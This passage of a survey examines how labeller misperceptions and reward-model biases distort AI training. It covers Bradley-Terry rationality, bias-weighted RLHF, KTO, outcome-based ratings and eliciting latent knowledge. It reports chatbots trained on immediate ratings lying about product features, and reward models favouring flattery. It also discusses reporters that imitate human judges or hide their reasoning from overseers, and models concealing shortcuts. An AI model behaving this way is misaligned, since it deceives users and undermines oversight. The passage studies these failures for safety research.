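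The Bradley-Terry formula contains a small version of this reversal. If β and all the values change sign, their product stays the same, and so do the predicted choices. Only the developers' requirement that β be positive rules out people who reliably choose what they value least. This assumption is sensible, but the choices can't confirm it. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because they concern what people value and what counts as reasoning well.

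Part of the argument is informal. Whether a program counts as short depends on the programming language, and the claim that believable theories are long rests on examples and on the failure of past attempts to find a short one. The basic impossibility result doesn't depend on either point.

People nevertheless recognise each other's mistakes all the time, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions not learned from observing behaviour alone. Asking people to correct themselves relies on the same assumptions. If a labeller measures the circles and changes their answer, most of us would say they have discovered a mistake, but the two choices would also fit a labeller who valued appearance before measuring and accuracy afterwards.

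How much this matters depends on the kind of error. For the circles and for base rates, a developer only has to assume that people want the real size or the correct probability. The right assumption is much less clear in the disease problem, where a developer who treats the choice people make under either wording as the error is taking a side in the dispute about what people want.

### Errors the reward model adds

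A reward model can also be wrong about what labellers prefer. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied five features that often mark text written by AI: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they used 100 questions and had GPT-4o write pairs of answers that differed mainly in that feature. In a pair for jargon, for example, one answer might mention blood pressure and weight, and the other might make the same point with "hemodynamic homeostasis" and "adipocyte lipolysis".

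Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The researchers compared these verdicts with those of four open reward models and three general models acting as judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). The models' preferences conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations, while choosing at random would conflict in about half.

Many of these pairs were probably close calls, which three people are too few to settle reliably, so part of the conflict is noise. But the models also consistently favoured the exaggerated features. Across the five features, the correlation between having more of the feature and being preferred was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people, who on average slightly preferred less of the feature.

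How often reward models and people disagreed varied a lot. Reward models chose the answer with a list 89.5% of the time, but people liked lists too, and the two disagreed on only about 15% of those pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed on more than half. Reward models chose the flattering answer about as often as people did, yet still disagreed with the majority on about 40% of pairs. An evaluator who compared only these rates would have missed the disagreement.

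The general models chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Developers who use such a model in place of human labellers could therefore train a policy to flatter more than people want.

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 examples from the data used to train the reward models. When only one of two answers used a list, labellers chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. The preference for jargon is weak, and labellers may have been rewarding the expertise that probably often comes with technical terms in ordinary answers. A reward model that can't judge expertise well can still detect technical terms, and will score an answer highly for them even when they add nothing.

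The labels in such a case are correct. The reward model has learned a clue that usually accompanies what people want, much as the eye uses sharpness to judge distance, and the clue fails when a policy learns to produce it without what people want. The evidence for this explanation is only correlational. The pairs were also short English exchanges that a model had rewritten, so jargon in natural text may have a different effect.

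Comparing a reward model's scores with fresh human judgements can reveal that the model scores jargon higher than people do. It would not reveal the error in the first example, where 70% of labellers preferred the wrong answer, because the model's scores would match the labellers' judgements. A developer can find that error only by checking the scores against answers known to be right.

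## Correcting reward learning for known biases

Psychologists have documented many of the errors that labellers make, so a developer can sometimes predict which labels are likely to be wrong. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving those labels less influence on the reward model. One of its examples is the Linda problem, where many people wrongly judge that Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller.

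### Giving suspect labels less weight

The method uses a second language model as a judge. The judge reads the question, both answers and the labeller's choice, and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. A formula then turns D into a value of β, the rationality parameter, for that one label:

β = logistic(k × (θ − D))

When a label's D equals θ, its β is one half, and k sets how sharply β falls as D rises past θ. Ordinary reward learning uses the same β for every label.

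In the main experiment, k was 30 and θ was 0.40. Suppose the judge gives one label a D of 0.2 and another a D of 0.6:

sound label: β = logistic(30 × 0.2) = logistic(6) = 0.998

suspect label: β = logistic(30 × −0.2) = logistic(−6) = 0.002

At the start of training, when the reward model scores both answers about equally, a label's effect on the scores is proportional to its β, so the sound label has about 400 times the effect of the suspect one. With k this large, the formula works almost like a filter, since β drops from 0.95 to 0.05 as D rises from 0.3 to 0.5.

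Suppose three labellers choose "feminist bank teller", each with a D of 0.6, and one chooses "bank teller", with a D of 0.2. If β is 1 for everyone, the wrong answer's reward is 1.10 higher than the right answer's. With the adjusted β values, the right answer's reward is about 5.6 higher, because the three suspect labels together carry less than 1% of the weight.

The formula can weaken a biased label but can't reverse it. If all four labellers had chosen "feminist bank teller", every label would still raise that answer's score, only more slowly. The method therefore works only if some labellers resist the bias, on this question or on similar ones.

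The judge rates the chosen answer because a misleading question can still produce a good label. Someone trained in statistics may choose "bank teller", which is especially useful because most people get the question wrong. Horter and colleagues tested this on a small dataset. When the weights depended only on whether the question tended to cause bias, the trained model answered 9.4% of questions correctly, about the same as with no correction. When the weights depended on the chosen answer, it answered 54.6% correctly.

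### A test with simulated labellers

The main experiment used about 29,000 test cases covering 29 biases. The researchers reduced each case to two options, the least and the most biased according to the dataset's own measure, and counted the least biased as correct. They generated the labels themselves instead of collecting them from people, with three favouring the biased option for every one favouring the correct one. They then trained a reward model and a policy, both based on the small open model Mistral-7B, and tested the policy on 2,900 questions it had not seen.

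The untrained model was correct 42.4% of the time. Ordinary training on the biased labels reduced this to 1.8%, while training with the adjusted β raised it to 67.6%. A quarter of the labels were correct, so ordinary training made the model more one-sided than its labellers. The researchers also varied the proportion of biased labels.

| Biased labels for each correct one | Correct answers, ordinary training | Correct answers, adjusted β |
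|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |
| Varied at random between questions | 49.3% | 83.7% |

Using a lower β for every label, such as 0.5 or 0.1, did no better than ordinary training, because the majority's favourite scores higher at any fixed β. Random values of β didn't help either, since they weaken sound and biased labels equally.

The method also worked on a second model, Qwen3-8B, though the gain over the untrained model was smaller (from 45.8% to 60.0%). The method hardly changed Mistral's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

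The other dataset had only 205 questions, 21 of them for testing. With the method, 49.2% of answers were correct, compared with about 10% with ordinary training. That was 8.3 percentage points better than the untrained model, a difference that could easily be chance with so few questions.

### What the judge has to know

How well the method works depends heavily on the judge. For 21 of the 29 biases, the judge identified the more biased option over 85% of the time, and accuracy on each rose by more than 80 points compared with ordinary training. For four others, the judge was right less than 55% of the time, and accuracy rose by at most one point. The average of 67.6% therefore includes some biases on which the method failed almost completely, though it succeeded almost completely on most.

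Horter and colleagues point out that even a judge little better than guessing did no further damage. But there was little room for further damage, because ordinary training had already left almost no correct answers.

They also added random noise to the judge's scores until its accuracy fell from 83% to 57%, and calculated that the weights would still do more good than harm, but they did not train a model with those weights. The results for individual biases are less encouraging, because the judge was less than 80% accurate on every bias where the method achieved almost nothing.

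Using the judge also required people who knew the right answers. For each bias, the researchers used 20 annotated examples to check whether the judge's scores tended to be backwards, and reversed them if so. They chose k and θ by how well the resulting weights separated correct choices from biased ones in a validation set. A developer couldn't take either step for a bias where nobody has the right answers.

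After these corrections, the judge correctly identified the more biased option on 82.2% of validation questions. Always choosing the option the judge considered less biased would therefore probably have done better than the trained model, which reached 67.6%. With a judge this accurate, it isn't obvious why the developer needs the labels.

One good reason to keep the labels is that they also record preferences the judge has no information about. If the judge detects no bias in a preference for a terse summary, that label keeps nearly its full weight. This would be an advantage over replacing the labellers with the judge, but the experiment couldn't show it because every case had one option that counted as correct. Horter and colleagues also expect that models can recognise a bias more easily than they can avoid it, and cite earlier work in which a strong model trained on a weaker model's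 labels outperformed the weaker model.

Real labels would probably be harder to sort than those in the experiment, where every wrong label favoured the option that a known bias predicts. The evaluators who watched the robot hand misjudged depth in a flat picture rather than making an error of reasoning, and a judge with the same camera view might well have agreed with them.

Horter and colleagues acknowledge that overruling what people say they prefer risks paternalism, but say they do so only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. They add that although mental shortcuts may help a person decide quickly, developers shouldn't unthinkingly pass them on to a model whose advice people may accept with little question.

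This is a good reply for the Linda problem and for base rates, where the labeller is wrong by a standard that most people accept once they understand it. It is weaker for the disease problem, where people dispute whether any unbiased preference exists. A judge that attributed a labeller's choice to the wording might be discarding what that person really wants. The formula doesn't prevent this, so the developer has to decide which biases the judge should look for.

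### Building loss aversion into training

Prospect theory is also the basis of *KTO* (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), a training method with a very different aim (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024). It uses a model of how people value gains and losses to decide what training should maximise, rather than trying to remove the effects of human psychology from the labels.

In Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 version of prospect theory, a typical person values a gain of x at x^0.88 and a loss of x at −2.25 × x^0.88. Losing $100 therefore hurts 2.25 times as much as winning $100 pleases, an asymmetry called loss aversion. Because the exponent is below 1, each additional dollar gained or lost matters slightly less than the one before.

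KTO learns from single answers marked good or bad, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For an answer marked good, it maximises

value = λ × logistic(c × (shift − reference point))

where the shift is the logarithm of how many times likelier the answer has become than it was under the reference model. The reference point is roughly the average shift across the policy's answers, c sets how quickly the curve flattens, and λ is the weight of the label. For an answer marked bad, the terms in the inner bracket swap places, so value rises as the answer becomes less likely.

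KTO weights good and bad answers separately, so a developer could make training loss-averse by giving bad answers a larger λ, but both weights are 1 by default. When one kind of label is rarer, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend setting the weights so that good answers count for 1 to 1.5 times as much as bad ones in total, which is the opposite of loss aversion. They suggest giving bad answers more weight for tasks such as preventing toxic output. In its usual form, KTO therefore keeps the reference point and flattening curve from prospect theory, but not loss aversion, the theory's best-known feature.

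On models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO did as well as or better than direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. In one experiment, switching from DPO to KTO raised a model's score on school maths problems from 40.0% to 53.5%. Modelling what pleases people does not obviously explain better arithmetic. Ethayarajh and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that the curve is nearly flat at both ends, so training mostly ignores labels that are very hard for the policy to fit. Many of those labels may be mistakes, though some may be correct but hard to learn.

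This could filter out careless labels, but it won't remove a shared error that is easy to learn, such as a preference for confident answers. When people disagree about the same two answers, KTO with equal weights makes the majority's choice relatively more likely, even if it is wrong. KTO can also improve accuracy if the labels favor accurate answers. *MR-Align* (2025) uses it to make reasoning models more factual.

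### Learning the bias from behaviour

Horter and colleagues started from a list of known biases. An older idea was to have a program learn people's biases from their behavior. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. A program that assumed the student was rational might infer that the student enjoys losing sleep over a deadline and then missing it. A program that had learned how people underestimate the time such tasks take would infer that the student wanted to finish on time.

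Behaviour alone can't separate values from errors, so Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar situations. They also assumed either that the person's goals were known in some of those situations, or that the person was close to rational. A neural network then learned how simulated people, some of whom were short-sighted or overconfident, planned routes across small grids with rewards and penalties.

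The researchers measured how much reward a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the goals the program had inferred. On average across the simulated people, the planner would collect 89.5% of the maximum when the network learned the bias from cases with known goals, and 79.7% when the network assumed that people were rational apart from random errors. When the network had neither known goals nor a starting assumption that people were nearly rational, the result was close to zero, roughly as one would expect from the impossibility proof.

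However, the network was a poor planner. When the simulated people were rational, an exact planning program reached 98.1%, while the two learning methods reached about 87%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the bias, at least with the networks of the time.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, studied how much it helps to model a bias correctly. They simulated people with several biases and found that treating these people as merely noisy could be worse than ignoring their behaviour and keeping the initial guess about their goals. Modelling the right kind of bias usually helped a lot, even when the program's estimate of the bias's strength was wrong.

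A biased person could reveal more about their goals than a rational one. In a simulated driving task, a driver who planned well ahead merged between two cars in much the same way whatever their preferred speed. A short-sighted driver left the road to overtake if they cared a lot about speed, and otherwise merged normally. A program that accounted for the short-sightedness could therefore infer something about the driver's goals. With four possible goals, the short-sighted driving supplied about half the information needed to identify the right one, and the far-sighted driving supplied almost none.

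These results come from simulations in which the researchers chose both the goals and the biases. They are still a good reason not to assume that labellers' errors are random, which is the assumption behind a fixed β. But a developer has to know which bias is present to use it as evidence, and real people have several at once.

### Crediting labels to what the labeller believed

A mistaken label can be useful if the developer knows what the labeller thought they were approving. A labeller who approves a hovering robot hand because it seems to be grasping a ball has shown that grasping is good. Lang and Forré propose giving the credit to grasping instead of hovering. Horter and colleagues' method would at best discard the label.

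In one of their examples, a reviewer misses a security hole in a piece of valid code and rates the code 1. If the reviewer has never noticed a hole in any of the code, the labels don't show how bad holes are, and they are consistent with a reward model that rewards holes. Suppose the reviewer also notices a hole in a similar piece of code and rates it −2. The difference shows that a hole lowers the rating by 3 points, so the first piece should also have scored −2. The developer can correct the first rating without asking the reviewer to look again, but only after learning that the reviewer missed the hole.

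To apply this to real labels, Lang and Forré suggest using two versions of a capable AI model. One reads the full record and represents what happened. The other imitates the labeller's understanding, including the mistakes. The developer finds which of the second version's internal features predict the labels and uses the same features in the first version to score the policy. If the second version represents the hovering hand as grasping, the labeller's approval is linked to grasping, so hovering doesn't raise the policy's score.

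The difficulty is making the second version misunderstand things as people do. Lang and Forré suggest telling it to think like a typical human evaluator, finetuning it, or using an earlier, less capable version of the model. They call this the most speculative part of the proposal and did not test any of these options. A model told to think like a person might give a person's answer while its internal features still represent the hand as empty, and the approval would then still attach to hovering.

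A simpler version may work when the labeller's only disadvantage is missing information. The developer trains the reward model on the labels using only what the labeller saw, such as the camera view, but gives it the full record of the hand and ball positions when it scores the policy. This wouldn't help with a labeller who had all the information and misjudged it, like the reviewer who read the code and missed the hole.

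### Judging after the outcome is known

Some errors disappear if people see the outcome of advice before rating it. *RLHS* describes a way to do this without waiting for real events. After a chatbot gives advice and the user makes a decision, another model simulates what happens next, and the evaluator sees that outcome before rating the advice.

Even an imperfect simulation prevents a shopping chatbot from earning a better rating by making a product sound better than it is. Exaggerating a television's quality can raise a customer's hopes, but it can't change the simulated result of buying the television. Errors in the simulation may still produce bad labels.

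The researchers trained shopping chatbots with both kinds of rating. All the training labels came from a language model that played the customer. With immediate ratings, simulated satisfaction rose during training while the actual value of the purchases fell. In one example, a chatbot falsely told a customer who needed 8K resolution that two of the products had it.

The researchers then ran a study with 200 people. Each had to find a product that met a requirement and could ask a chatbot about features and prices before deciding whether to buy. Value was −1 for buying a product that didn't meet the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For buying a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

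| Average result | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual value | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (buyers returning the product) | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected only immediate ratings would have seen almost no difference between the two chatbots, much as OpenAI's tests with users missed GPT-4o's sycophancy.

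Shopping suits this method because the outcome is clear and comes quickly. The experiment also had a table of every product's features, so there was a right answer to reveal. *RLHS* acknowledges that decisions with many stages would need more elaborate simulations.

A single outcome can also mislead when the advice is about probability. Suppose a model correctly tells patients with a positive screening test that their chance of disease is about 2%. About one in 51 of them will have the disease and may rate the answer badly. To judge the answer, a developer would have to compare the stated probability with the results for many patients. Similarly, in the disease problem, learning that the gamble failed wouldn't show that it was the wrong choice.

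### Rewards that come from a check

When a program can check an answer, the reward doesn't have to depend on anyone's impression. A program that draws Ebbinghaus figures can compare answers with the circle sizes it used, and one that writes screening problems can calculate the correct answers with Bayes' rule. Tests can check code, and a proof checker can check a formal proof. If the reward comes from these checks, labellers who misperceive the circles or ignore base rates can't affect it.

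Training can amplify a correct signal as strongly as a mistaken one. Suppose a model gives the right answer 10% of the time, and a check scores right answers 1 and wrong answers 0. With the penalty strength τ at 0.1, the best policy gives the right answer more than 99.9% of the time.

A check only catches the errors it tests for, though, as with the two easy tests that Wen and colleagues used to reward programs. Similarly, if the middle circles are equal in every training picture, a model can earn full marks by always answering "the same size". So the developer has to include pictures in which one middle circle really is bigger, both with and without the misleading surroundings.

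Developers could also use questions with known answers to test which biases a judge like Horter and colleagues' can detect before relying on it to weigh labels. But this works only if the test questions resemble the ones whose labels the judge will weigh. A judge that detects base-rate neglect in a textbook problem may miss it in a conversation with a patient who never mentions how common the disease is.

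A program can confirm that the model applied Bayes' rule correctly to a real patient, but not that it used the right base rate for the patient's age and symptoms.

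## Training a model to report what it knows when people cannot check

A model may know things that neither its developers nor any program can confirm. Training it to report them is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) introduced this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, using the story of a diamond in a vault. They wrote the paper for the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation.

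In the story, an AI operates the vault's machinery to protect the diamond. One part of the AI, the predictor, uses the camera footage so far to predict what the camera would show after a possible series of actions. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, another model learns to predict their judgements, and the system searches for actions that will score well. Many of these actions are too complicated for people to follow. Some could end with a fake diamond on the pedestal, or with a picture in front of the camera while a thief carries the real diamond away. The footage would still look good, just as the hovering robot hand seemed to be grasping.

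The predictor probably has to work out that such a theft will happen in order to predict what the camera will show afterward. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" More cameras would also help, but the researchers don't want to depend on them, because a capable enough system might fool those too.

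### Two reporters that pass the same training

Developers can train the reporter on situations that people understand completely, and hope that it will also answer correctly in situations they don't understand. But two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. A direct translator puts the predictor's information about the diamond into words. A human simulator reports what a person would conclude from only the actions and the predicted footage.

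| What happens to the diamond | What a person would say | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays on the pedestal | "It is there" | "It is there" | "It is there" |
| A thief takes it in full view of the camera | "It is gone" | "It is gone" | "It is gone" |
| A thief takes it behind a convincing picture | "It is there" | "It is gone" | "It is there" |

People can label the first two situations correctly, and both reporters match those labels. People would get the last one wrong, so including that label in the training data would reward the human simulator for copying the mistake.

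Misperceptions have the same effect. If people misjudge 1% of 10,000 training examples in a predictable way, the direct translator will disagree with 100 labels and the human simulator with none. Christiano and colleagues mostly set this problem aside because they thought mistaken labels would be easier to deal with than choosing between two reporters that both fit perfect labels. They suggest penalising an answer only when a person is confident that another is better, having a second AI point out how the person might be wrong, and rechecking the few labels that most favour the human simulator.

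These measures should catch slips, but they would work less well on a shared misperception. People are often confident about what they misperceive, and may make the same mistake when they recheck. By the report's estimate, if a reporter needs 10,000 labels, their error rate must be well below one in 10,000, but the students who judged Ebbinghaus circles by eye were wrong 71% of the time. The second AI could help if it suggested a decisive test, such as measuring the circles.

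### Proposed remedies and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues test ideas by imagining a builder, who proposes a method for training the reporter, and a breaker, who looks for any conceivable case, however unlikely, in which the method would produce a human simulator. A counterexample therefore shows that the method isn't guaranteed to work, but it might still work on most real models.

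One proposal is to penalise complex reporters, which favours the direct translator only if it is simpler than the human simulator. It can be simpler, because it needs only a rule for finding the diamond in the predictor's representation of the world, while the human simulator needs a whole model of how people reason about the vault. But the complexity of that rule depends on the representation. If the predictor tracks individual atoms, the translator needs a complicated rule for recognising which arrangements of atoms are diamonds. The human simulator stays the same size however strange the representation becomes, so at some point it will be the simpler of the two.

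The report illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. In the example, people can't see single cells and know only larger objects, some of which drift diagonally or flicker. A direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, so doubling the number of cells doubles what it must store. The human description, such as "it drifts diagonally", grows more slowly, so for large enough objects the human simulator is shorter than the direct translator.

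Penalising slow reporters looked more promising. The predictor has already worked out what happens, so a direct translator may only have to look it up, while a human simulator must reason from the footage to a conclusion. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that suitably hard training questions would make the simulator slower. But they found a case where a reporter could save time by being wrong. A thief first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond in place, and will take the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the thief has tampered with the camera, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it is not yet certain whether it is. A reporter penalised for slowness could stop there and say that the diamond is safe.

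The Alignment Research Center then offered prizes for better ideas, and 32 of the 197 proposals won between $5,000 and $20,000. *ELK prize results* describes the main types of proposal. Several entrants proposed penalising a reporter for how much its internal activity helps another model predict people's answers, including answers they were unsure of. The prediction should be easy if the reporter is simulating people and harder if it is translating.

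The counterexample is a human simulator whose workings are scrambled so that no other model can use them. Scrambling adds some complexity, but if the original simulator was much simpler than the direct translator, the scrambled one may still be simpler. Training with the penalty would then produce a reporter that still simulates a human but hides that it does so. Nobody showed that ordinary training would find such a reporter, though the organisation thought fairly simple forms of scrambling would be enough.

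Consistency checks compare a reporter's answers across situations. In one prize-winning proposal, a thief repeatedly puts a screen showing the diamond in front of the camera, twice as fast each time. The camera records the screen going up in the first nine attempts, but on the tenth it goes up between two frames. A human simulator will report that the diamond is missing after each of the first nine attempts and safe after the tenth, although almost nothing about the theft has changed. A direct translator will give much the same answer for the ninth and tenth attempts, so developers could penalise sudden jumps in a reporter's answers.

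This requires a measure of how much the world has changed, and the obvious measure is how much the predictor's internal state has changed. That fails if the predictor stores its knowledge as something like sentences, because adding "not" changes a sentence only slightly but changes its meaning a lot. More generally, a reporter might learn to invent stories that pass every check people can apply. If the checks depend only on how people reason, inventing such a story could be easier than translating a very complicated predictor. Christiano and colleagues call this argument "very far from watertight" and think some consistency check might still give the direct translator a large advantage.

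### When simulating people is easier

All these counterexamples rely on a predictor whose representation of the world is hard to translate into human terms. If its concepts are close to ours, translation may take only a short lookup, and the direct translator may be both simpler and faster than a reporter that simulates people. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so there is some reason to expect their concepts to be close to ours. But a model that predicts human text must also predict what people will say, including their mistakes. A reporter built on such a model could reuse that ability instead of learning to simulate people from scratch.

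Which reporter is easier to learn may therefore differ from question to question. A vision model that measures circles accurately needs little translation to report their sizes, so training on correct labels might well produce a direct translator. A model making a long economic forecast may rely on patterns that have no human name, while what an economist would say is easy to predict.

### What correct feedback can achieve

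*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, June 2026) expresses the argument mathematically. It uses causal influence diagrams, in which arrows connect facts about the world, a model's decisions and its reward. In one example, a model answers questions about the weather from measurements of temperature, rain and wind. Sunshine affects those measurements, but the developers have no record of it, so the diagram has an arrow from sunshine to the measurements but none from sunshine to the reward.

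They define a truthful answer as one that is true, and an honest answer as the one the model considers most likely. A football referee who relies on linesmen with 99% accuracy will sometimes be honest but wrong. Suppose an infallible video review later gives the referee one point for each correct decision and nothing for a wrong one. The expected score for a decision equals the referee's own probability that it is correct:

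expected score for "offside" = probability of offside, in the referee's view

If feedback is correct, a referee who can't always know the truth still does best by giving the answer that seems most likely, which is the honest one. Friedl and colleagues prove that a highly capable model's honest answers are also true when it has enough information to determine the answer.

As with preference labels, occasional random mistakes in the feedback don't remove the incentive to answer honestly, but a misperception that most evaluators share makes the false answer earn more reward. Friedl and colleagues call mistakes that the model can predict "learnable." They prove that if training feedback contains learnable mistakes, every model that earns the highest possible reward will be a simulator of its evaluators.

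Perfect feedback avoids that result but can't guarantee honesty. In another of their examples, a model learns to judge whether code is correct, and an engineer labels every training example correctly. The model could learn to say whether the code works or whether the engineer would think it works, because both give the same answers on the training examples. The answers differ only when someone later submits code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to find. If the training method doesn't favor one model over another that behaves equally well in training, it may produce either.

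The paper's title is broader than its theorem. Friedl and colleagues show that training cannot guarantee an honest model if the method judges models only by their behaviour and doesn't favour any among those that are equally successful. They don't say how often training produces a simulator, and their proof doesn't cover methods that favour honest models for some other reason, such as their speed. They also assume that the model and its developers divide the world into the same variables, so they don't address the problem of identifying a diamond when a model represents the world as atoms.

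### Learning from a weaker teacher

A direct test would start with a model that has the correct information, train it on answers from people who share a misperception, and compare its reports with measurements kept out of the training. Each of the main experiments includes only part of this test.

In 2023, researchers began using a weak model to stand in for people. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes how the weak model labels examples and a stronger model trains on those labels. The stronger model stands in for a future system that knows more than people do. It often becomes more accurate than the weak model, which is called weak-to-strong generalisation. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives the usual explanation, that the strong model already understands the task and the labels only show it which task to do. The 2023 researchers also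 tried changing the training objective to make the strong model more confident in its own predictions.

How well this works depends on whether the teacher's errors are predictable. If a teacher gets 20% of its labels wrong at random, a student can't predict the errors, so the best it can do is learn the true pattern, which agrees with 80% of the labels. If the same 20% of errors instead always occur on drawings with misleading surroundings, a student that learns when they happen can agree with every label. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, summarise the 2023 results as showing that the student avoided some but not all of the teacher's errors, and did better if it had first trained on related material without labels.

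Some of a weak model's errors are systematic, but their causes differ from those of human misperceptions. A small model may fail a question because the text is too difficult for it, whereas people misjudge the circles because of how vision works. Two papers study biased teachers directly. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) proposes retraining the student on the examples where it is most confident, which would help only if the student is more confident in true answers than in biased ones. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows mathematically that when the student's earlier data and the teacher's labels are both biased, generally no mixture of the two will approach the right answer, however much data there is. A language model may have this problem if it learned a misconception from human text and then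 trains on labels from people who share it.

### Reading the answer from inside the model

The direct translator gets its answer from the predictor's internal state, and researchers have tried something similar with language models. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) finetuned models on 12 datasets to make systematic errors if and only if the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to look for the right answer while the model was giving the wrong one. They trained the probes only on prompts without "Bob", according to *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024), which repeated the experiment.

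Mallen and colleagues measured how well a probe separates true from false using the AUROC, which is the chance that it scores a random true statement above a random false one. The best kind of probe recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between contexts where the models answered truthfully and contexts where they didn't. It recovered 75% on questions harder than those used to train it. A separate method that looked for unusual internal activity could flag the untruthful answers with an AUROC of 0.95.

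These models still encoded some information about the truth while giving false answers. But the errors were artificial and easy to identify, because they occurred only when "Bob" was present. The models had to answer correctly the rest of the time, so it was useful for them to keep computing the right answer. Human misperceptions have no such marker, and a model trained on them throughout may never learn the truth. The probes also had to be trained on correct answers. Developers can get these for illusions by measuring the drawings, but not for questions that nobody can answer.

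### Common falsehoods and training without labels

TruthfulQA, a test from 2021, asks questions that invite common misconceptions. One asks which cities get less rainfall than Boston. A model that imitates human text can pick up these misconceptions because many people have written them down. These human errors are systematic, but they come from the text rather than from labellers.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, used the test to try out a method that needs no human labels. A pretrained model labels a set of claims as true or false, and a program searches for the labels that fit together best:

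score = α × how well the model can predict each label from the others − number of contradictions

The number α sets how much predictability counts. A contradiction might be two different answers to the same question that are both marked true. The search starts with about eight random labels and adds or changes one label at a time. The model then trains on the resulting labels.

When asked directly, the pretrained models often did no better than guessing, even with a carefully chosen prompt. After training on its own labels, Llama 3 70B did about as well on TruthfulQA as it did after training on the correct ones. The model could therefore distinguish many misconceptions from facts, although it didn't when asked directly. However, the test had been public for four years, so the model may have learned some of the answers from discussions of it.

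Wen and colleagues also found that, on a dataset of helpful and harmless answers, training a model on its own labels worked better than training it on human labels that each came from one person. But the test counted the majority vote of four people as correct, so a higher score meant closer agreement with the majority. The method may therefore have removed noise in individual people's labels without correcting any error that most people share.

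Their other comparison had an independent ground truth. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, five people picked the man's post 60% of the time, and the method picked it 80% of the time. Of these experiments, this one came closest to showing a model outperforming mistaken human judges, but the researchers didn't establish whether the five people were misled in the same direction or mostly guessing.

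The method finds whatever idea makes the labels fit together, which may not be the truth. It did no better than chance when the researchers defined good poems as those that mention the sun, because the model had no information about this preference. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a range of similar methods on harder cases in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They gave models one right and one wrong solution to a maths problem, and added a sentence in which a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random. In other versions, they added punctuation or changed the tense. The methods did worse when the added feature was conspicuous. When the task was to identify which political statements were factually correct, most methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead.

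No method that Canavan and colleagues tried was reliable, even when they combined the search for coherence with training on easy questions that have known answers. The features they added were artificial, but they say human beliefs could also be more salient to a model than truth. A popular misconception is coherent and easy to predict, so a search for coherent labels could select it.

### Telling the model who is judging

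If a model can predict its evaluators' mistakes, developers could try describing the evaluators during training and then asking for the answer a better evaluator would want. Harris and colleagues tested this on one-digit sums. A user proposed an answer, and the model had to say whether it was correct. For a wrong answer, saying "incorrect" always earned 1 point, while agreeing with the user earned between 0.5 and 1.5 points, depending on how suggestible the evaluator was. The prompt stated the evaluator's suggestibility. After training, the researchers set it to zero, a level the model had never seen.

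On average, the model wrongly agreed 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% after ordinary training and 47.6% when the descriptions were shuffled. Its accuracy was 73.8%, compared with 51.5% after ordinary training. These averages combine six runs in which the method worked well and three in which it failed. The Alignment Research Center had considered a similar idea for its vault, labelling the training data by how careful the evaluators were, but feared that a model would behave badly at any level of care that its training could never have produced. The six good runs show that this need not happen, at least for sums that the model can easily do.

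The results were weaker when Harris and colleagues trained a model on politically slanted articles. Describing the slant during training and asking for an unbiased answer afterwards raised even-handedness from 49.8% to 64.8%. But the model had scored 82.0% before training on the articles, so the method undid only part of the drop.

In both experiments, the researchers created the bias themselves, so they could describe it exactly. Developers could add descriptions to human labels too, such as "judged by eye" or "measured on screen", but they would have to know how each labeller reached a judgement. They would also need to check whether the model, when asked about a drawing nobody has measured, gives the answer that measuring it would give.

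### Rewarding a separate confession

In December 2025, OpenAI announced a method that leaves the main reward unchanged and asks the model for a second output. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (OpenAI, 2025) calls this output a confession. In it, the model reports whether it broke instructions or took shortcuts. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests confessions to uncover hidden AI misbehavior* identifies the model as a version of GPT-5 Thinking. The confession earns a reward only for honesty, and admitting to a trick doesn't reduce the reward for the original answer.

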